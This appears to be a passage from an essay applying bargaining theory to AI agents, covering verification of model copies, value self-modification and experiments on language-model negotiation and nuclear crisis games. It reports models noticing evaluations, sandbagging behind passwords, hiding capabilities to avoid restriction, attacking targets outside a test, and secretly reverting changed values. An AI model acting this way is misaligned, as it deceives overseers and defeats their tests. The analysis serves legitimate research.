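But the copy might behave differently if it suspected a test. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and found that the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment (how well its aims fit those of its developers and users).

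Small differences in the situation can also change behaviour greatly. In simulated security exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. A would therefore have to reproduce B's real circumstances closely, including any instructions from B's owner. In *Spilling the Beans*, the hidden objectives came from the models' instructions, so studying the weights alone could not have revealed them.

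### Knowing that the copy is genuine

All of this assumes that A inspects a copy of the same agent it negotiates with. B could hand over a harmless version and use a different one to negotiate. The devices proposed for conditional disclosure have the same problem, because each has to read the program the other side is actually using.

A could ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers. This would expose a crude substitute, but a model like those in the sandbagging game could give the same answers as a harmless copy unless a question contained the model's password.

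A better check uses a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole file that changes if any weight changes. A can compute the fingerprint of its copy, but it also needs the fingerprint of the running model, and B could lie about that. A secure chip in B's computer could measure the model as it loads and sign the result with a key that B cannot access. A would then have to trust the chip's maker instead of B. Alternatively, both agents could run on computers that a neutral party controls.

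The fingerprint would have to cover B's instructions, memory and tools as well as its weights. Even then, it would apply only to the machines A checks, and B might have other copies elsewhere or keep one offline until needed. Handing over a full copy is also risky for B, because A could search it for weaknesses or use it for A's own purposes.

If every copy of B has the same weights and instructions, A could learn what all of them want by examining one genuine copy. But p depends on how many copies there are, and B may hide some. So if A could verify a single copy, it might find B's resolve easier to read than B's strength.

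## Predictions for AI agents that see capabilities but not values

An agent that could inspect a genuine copy of its opponent might learn how much the opponent was willing to lose. Agents that meet as strangers will usually know less. They may know each other's test scores and roughly how much computing power each has, while their aims and instructions stay private. The bargaining models yield four predictions about such agents.

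*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that general progress in AI may not solve the problem of failed bargaining, because the failures come from strategic incentives and not from a lack of ability. However well an agent reasons, it still faces the risk-return trade-off. The paper cites Fearon's work on uncertainty about capabilities and objectives but treats the two together, so it leaves open what happens when agents can see only capabilities.

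### Demands and breakdowns

Fearon's ultimatum result implies that demands should closely follow measured capability, while the rate of breakdown should barely change. In the earlier example, a visible upgrade that raised A's chance of winning by 0.3 would raise its demand by the same amount and leave the risk of refusal at 37.5%.

The prediction would fail if the agents knew almost nothing about each other's strength beforehand, or if the upgrade also changed the costs of fighting, as in Sechser's model of coercion.

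Agents may also bargain badly. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) describes a game in which one language model played all three representatives. One representative asked for a plan, another made the only offer, and all three voted. A single no vote gave every group its fallback payoff. The proposer could see all the payoffs, and two of the four plans would have left everyone better off, yet only 6 of 60 games ended in a deal that helped everyone. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31.

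As the bargaining model assumes, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative of the losing group vetoed each of the other 83. Most offers failed because the proposer did not use information it already had. For agents like these, presenting that information more clearly might prevent more breakdowns than adding information about strength.

### Claims that cost nothing

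Fearon's result on cheap talk implies that an agent's claims about its values should carry little information when the two sides' interests conflict. Any B can write that its user will never accept less than 0.35, whether or not that is true.

The prediction could fail outside ultimatums, where Trager showed that the size of a demand can sometimes reveal resolve. Reputation could also make claims more informative. An AI model may negotiate through thousands of copies, and one copy's bluff could make opponents distrust all of them. In the earlier example, where A called one bluff in four, honesty was better than bluffing only if a caught bluffer lost at least 0.45 in later disputes. One agent might never lose that much, but 100 copies that each lost 0.005 would lose 0.5 in total. The combined loss deters a copy from bluffing only if it cares about what the other copies lose. A developer probably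 would care, but a copy working for a single user might not.

### Who would resist a division by strength

When only resolve is hidden, Fey and Ramsay's split of p to 1 − p can always keep the peace, but it gives agents nothing extra for being resolute. Whether resolute agents resist it depends on who makes the offer.

When p = 0.6, a type of B with no cost of fighting gets 0.4 under both the split and A's best ultimatum, and every other type does better under the split. Even a very resolute B therefore has no reason to object to the split, unless it hopes to make the demand itself.

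The more resolute A is, the more reason it has to object. If fighting would reduce A's payoff by 0.3, A gains only about 0.006 by making an ultimatum instead of accepting the split. The gain rises to 0.056 if fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1, and to 0.1 if fighting would not reduce it at all. Resolute agents that can make ultimatums should therefore resist most strongly.

A negotiation platform could weaken that resistance by allowing counteroffers, since A loses less by accepting the split if it can't make a final demand. The rule would still fail if the agents disagreed about p by more than their costs of fighting. Getting them to agree on p may be harder than overcoming the resistance, because a time horizon can change so much with the way testers count cheating.

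### Building what others can see

Dividing the prize by visible strength gives agents a reason to arm and affects which capabilities they choose. Suppose B's chance of winning is 0.4 and its cost of fighting is 0.1. For 0.1, B can buy either computing power that A can count or a secret way into A's systems. Either would raise B's chance of winning to 0.6.

With the computing power, B's share rises to 0.6, which leaves 0.5 after the expense. With the secret, B's share stays at 0.4 and it has to fight to benefit. A fight is worth 0.5 to B, or 0.4 after the expense, which is no better than buying nothing. B therefore does better with the computing power.

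Agents have the same incentive to raise their test scores. An agent that raised its score without getting better at fighting would still get a larger share until its opponent noticed. If many agents did this, measured strength would become a worse guide to p, and the split would become less stable.

Other pressures encourage agents to hide their capabilities. A high score on a test of dangerous skills might lead a developer or government to restrict the agent, which gives it a reason to underperform. An agent with a secret method of attack will probably keep it secret under any rule for dividing the prize, because the method loses its value once the target can repair the weakness.

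### Changing values instead of faking them

So far B has either had high resolve or pretended to. An AI agent might have a third option, which is to change its own values so that it really will refuse a low offer. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give three conditions that are likely to hold in most such cases:

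1. The agent expects the change to make it better off by its old values.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its values.

They illustrate the benefit with two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one has changed itself so that it would suffer enormously from getting less than $80, the other will probably give it $80. If both have done this, both get nothing.

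The third condition matters because a secret change cannot influence the other side's offer. Suppose p is 0.6, B's cost of fighting is 0.2, and A plans to demand 0.75. B would accept, because the remaining 0.25 is more than the 0.2 it expects from fighting. Suppose B then changes its values so that it will fight rather than accept less than 0.35. If A sees the change, it demands 0.65 and B gets 0.35. If A doesn't see it, A still demands 0.75, B fights, and B can expect only 0.2 by its old values. The change is worthwhile only if the chance that A notices it is more than one third.

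A might also expect such a change without seeing it. A would then demand 0.65, and B would get 0.35 whether or not it had really changed. A real change would bring B nothing more, and it could hurt B if A happened to demand more than 0.65. B therefore has no reason to make a hidden change, and A has no good reason to expect one. The same applies to an owner who hires a tough negotiator under a secret contract. The contract can make the negotiator refuse offers that the owner would have taken, but terms the other side can't see give it no reason to offer more.

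An agent would do better still by keeping its old values while convincing others that it had changed them. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might really change its values but hide a program that later restores the old ones. Other agents would look for evidence that is hard to fake, and many agents might adopt values that are easy to check in their code.

A good reputation also matters less to an agent that can change its values. If it breaks a promise, it could regain trust by visibly changing them, so it has less to lose by breaking the promise.

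Miller and colleagues give arguments and simple games but no general model, and they say they are very uncertain about which changes an agent would make. Still, their $100 example suggests a danger that better transparency could increase. If agents can prove they have changed, each has a reason to change before the other does. If two agents changed at the same time, there might be no settlement that both would accept.

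### Where agents differ from states

An agent can learn about another agent built on the same model by asking what it would do in the other's place. Rival governments lack this source of information. Hammond and colleagues mention reasoning from similarity as one way for agents to coordinate when they know little about each other, but most research on such coordination has used simple games in which the agents share a goal.

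The benefit in a dispute could be large. Suppose half of all agents are resolute, with a cost of 0.05, and the rest have a cost of 0.2. Suppose also that copies of the same model have the same resolve 90% of the time. With p = 0.6, a resolute A makes the large demand if it thinks B is less than 60% likely to be resolute. An irresolute A makes the large demand if it thinks that probability is below 37.5%.

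If A ignores the similarity, it puts the chance that B is resolute at 50%. A resolute A then makes the large demand and usually meets a resolute B, so 45% of all disputes end in a fight. If A takes the similarity into account, a resolute A makes the safe demand. Only an irresolute A makes the large demand, and it rarely meets a resolute B, so fights fall to 5% of all disputes.

Instructions from users can undo this advantage. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, gives a buyer its reservation price in the prompt, tells it never to reveal that price, and asks it to work out the seller's. Two copies with identical weights could therefore have completely different limits. If the copies' resolve depends on unrelated instructions but A still assumes that copies match, an irresolute A makes the large demand, and its opponent is resolute half the time. The overall chance of a fight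 is then 25%.

A user's instructions also reveal an agent's limit more exactly than most secrets reveal a state's resolve, because anyone who obtained the prompt could read the limit directly. But the limit may not be final, because a user whose agent reports a refusal can write new instructions. In that case the user's resolve is what matters, and even a perfect inspection of the agent would not reveal it.

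The third difference is that developers can train agents to be honest. If A knew that B always told the truth, B's word would prove its resolve, and the earlier agreement in which A demands p plus half of B's proven cost would need no inspection. But under a plain ultimatum, an honest B that had to answer A's questions would do worse. A would demand everything B was willing to concede, and with p = 0.6, B's average payoff would fall from 0.278 to 0.2. Users would then have a reason to prefer less honest agents.

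Silence may not protect an honest agent either. Miller and colleagues describe an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids just the fields if it can't tell which it faces. An honest agent with a strong castle would say so, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak (unravelling). The honest agent therefore loses its castle half the time. An agent known to lie would always suffer only a raid, because the attacker can't learn anything from what it says.

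Hammond and colleagues list truthful AI as a research direction and point to the revelation principle. But a procedure in which agents report honestly can still reproduce the fights from the original bargaining, as in Fey and Ramsay's crisis game. Honesty prevents a fight only if the agents also use what they learn to choose a peaceful settlement.

### How language models bargain over hidden limits

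*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reports the closest test of hidden reservation values. Two copies of a language model played a buyer and a seller of everyday goods, such as a kilogram of rice. The seller's minimum price for the rice ranged from $1.20 to $2.10, and the buyer's maximum ranged from $2.10 to $3.00. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and named a price. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint between the two. If that never happened, both got nothing.

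Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran 80 negotiations for each of five models in each of four conditions. Each side always knew its own limit. In one condition both sides also knew the other's limit, in two only one side did, and in the last neither did. An agent that did not know the other's limit knew the range it fell within.

| Seller's average share of the gains from trade | Both informed | Only seller informed | Only buyer informed | Neither informed |
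|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 29% | 68% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 28% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 33% | 62% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 41% | 67% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43% | 42% | 64% | 60% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that when only one side was informed, the uninformed side got the larger share, the opposite of what they expected from game theory. The informed side tended to concede toward an ambitious opening offer from the uninformed side, whose ignorance of how little was available may have worked like a commitment to ask for more.

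Another model, GPT-5.2, scored honesty and credulity in each conversation from 0 to 4, using the true limits. Informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 for honesty, where 1 meant making misleading claims that were technically true and 2 meant withholding information without lying. Uninformed agents averaged between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, where 2 meant evaluating claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them. When neither side knew the other's limit, most credulity scores were below 2.

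The informed agents gained no visible advantage from their misleading claims. This fits the prediction about cheap talk only loosely, because there was no condition without messages for comparison. The paper also gives two conflicting explanations. One attributes the price differences to concessions by credulous, uninformed agents, but the results show that those agents came out ahead.

Between 97.5% and 100% of negotiations ended in a deal, whatever the agents knew. The design made this easier, because every possible buyer and seller would accept a price of $2.10 for the rice. Similarly, when only resolve is hidden, every possible bargainer would accept the split at p. The results suggest that language models can usually reach a deal when a safe one exists. They don't show how often a model that could make a final demand would risk the safe deal by demanding a better one.

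Hidden limits can still block a deal. In one negotiation in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had the least information the experiment allowed. At the final price of 26, the seller would have gained 3.6 and the buyer 0.6, but the seller rejected it and both got nothing.

Training can also make agents greedier and less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with its own gains from trade as the reward. Training it as a buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the available gains and its honesty score by 0.35. Training it as a seller raised the price by 35% to 47% and lowered honesty by as much as 0.72. In one case the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. An agent may fail to keep to a limit written in its prompt, so that limit is not always a real reservation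 value.

When the same model trained in both roles against itself, it reached fewer deals. When only one side was informed, the total gains fell by up to 14% of what was available. The model's messages stayed bland while its offers became more extreme. Hammond and colleagues report a similar result from finance, where an agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a benchmark and mislead other traders. Honesty training may not survive later training for profit, although the bargaining result comes from a single small model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

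### Visible forces and judged resolve

Price negotiations have no equivalent of p, because there is no fight to win. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three language models in charge of nuclear-armed states in a simulated crisis. One state had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army. Each turn, both leaders saw an assessment of both sides' forces, which might show that a state had 39% of total conventional power and 57% of total nuclear power. Strength was therefore fairly visible. Resolve was not, although the briefings hinted at the other leader's temperament.

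On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides acted at the same time, and the side that escalated further gained territory. Nuclear-level actions sometimes escalated by accident, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. Payne ran 21 games totaling 329 turns, including one game in which each model played a copy of itself.

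| Model | Actions that matched its signals | Opponents' ratings of its resolve as highly credible | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 46% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 51% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 26% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

(The wins leave out the games between copies.)

Payne measures resolve by whether a model followed through on its stated objectives, which is different from willingness to bear the losses of a fight. GPT-5.2 scored well partly because it promised restraint and then showed it. Claude's signals matched its actions 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At middle levels, its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time, and its opponents failed to adapt.

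An opponent's past behaviour can mislead. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes on the next turn, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2 usually did less than it announced, and had forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2's earlier restraint was weak evidence of what it would do once a loss was about to become final.

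Payne also concludes that nuclear superiority brought GPT-5.2 no benefit while opponents doubted that it would use its weapons. The evidence for this is thin because the state with more nuclear power had the weaker army, GPT-5.2 played only four games without a deadline against other models, and the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too.

Opponents reduced their escalation after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. But the game had no way to agree on a division of the territory, and fighting reduced a side's forces without directly reducing its score. The models therefore had little to gain from the kind of settlement that makes war inefficient in Fearon's theory, so their behavior seems to be weak evidence against the idea that agents prefer a settlement to a costly fight.

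The game is also a poor test of cheap talk. Each side saw the other's announcement only after both had acted, so an announcement could not affect the opponent's choice on that turn. It could still affect later turns, mainly by showing whether the side that made it kept its word.

A shared origin did not always keep the peace in games between copies. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear levels by the fourth turn, and their game ended in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each model played only one such game, so the difference could be chance, but it fits the idea that which traits copies share matters more than how similar they are. Two agents that each correctly expect the other to escalate may both escalate.

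GPT-5.2 also misread Claude by assuming that Claude reasoned the same way it did. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had signalled, GPT-5.2 attributed this to Claude's poor judgement of its own behaviour, while Payne interprets it as a deliberate strategy. An agent that predicts its opponent's behaviour by assuming they reason alike first needs to know whether they do.

### The missing comparison

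Neither of these experiments varies the visibility of strength and of resolve separately. Miceli-Barone and colleagues vary what agents know about each other's limits but have no measure of strength, and Payne shows both sides' forces in every game. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, varies the buyer's private level of demand, which side proposes first and how patient the two sides are. That design could help test the role of proposal power, but it also has no fight that either side could win.

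The four-group comparison proposed for human players would be easier to run with AI agents, because a prompt can state or hide p and each side's cost of fighting. Miceli-Barone and colleagues spent roughly $1,000 on 1,280 negotiations between commercial models, or about 80 cents each. At that price, it would cost about $27,000 to compare two groups of 17,000 bargains, which is enough to detect the small predicted effect of seeing strength. With the wider range of strengths, two groups of 60 would cost less than $100. Ultimatums need fewer messages than six rounds of haggling, so the real costs could be lower.

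As with human players, the group with nothing hidden would show whether the agents act on the numbers they are given. Running each group with copies of one model and again with different models would show whether agents judge each other's resolve better when they are copies of the same model.
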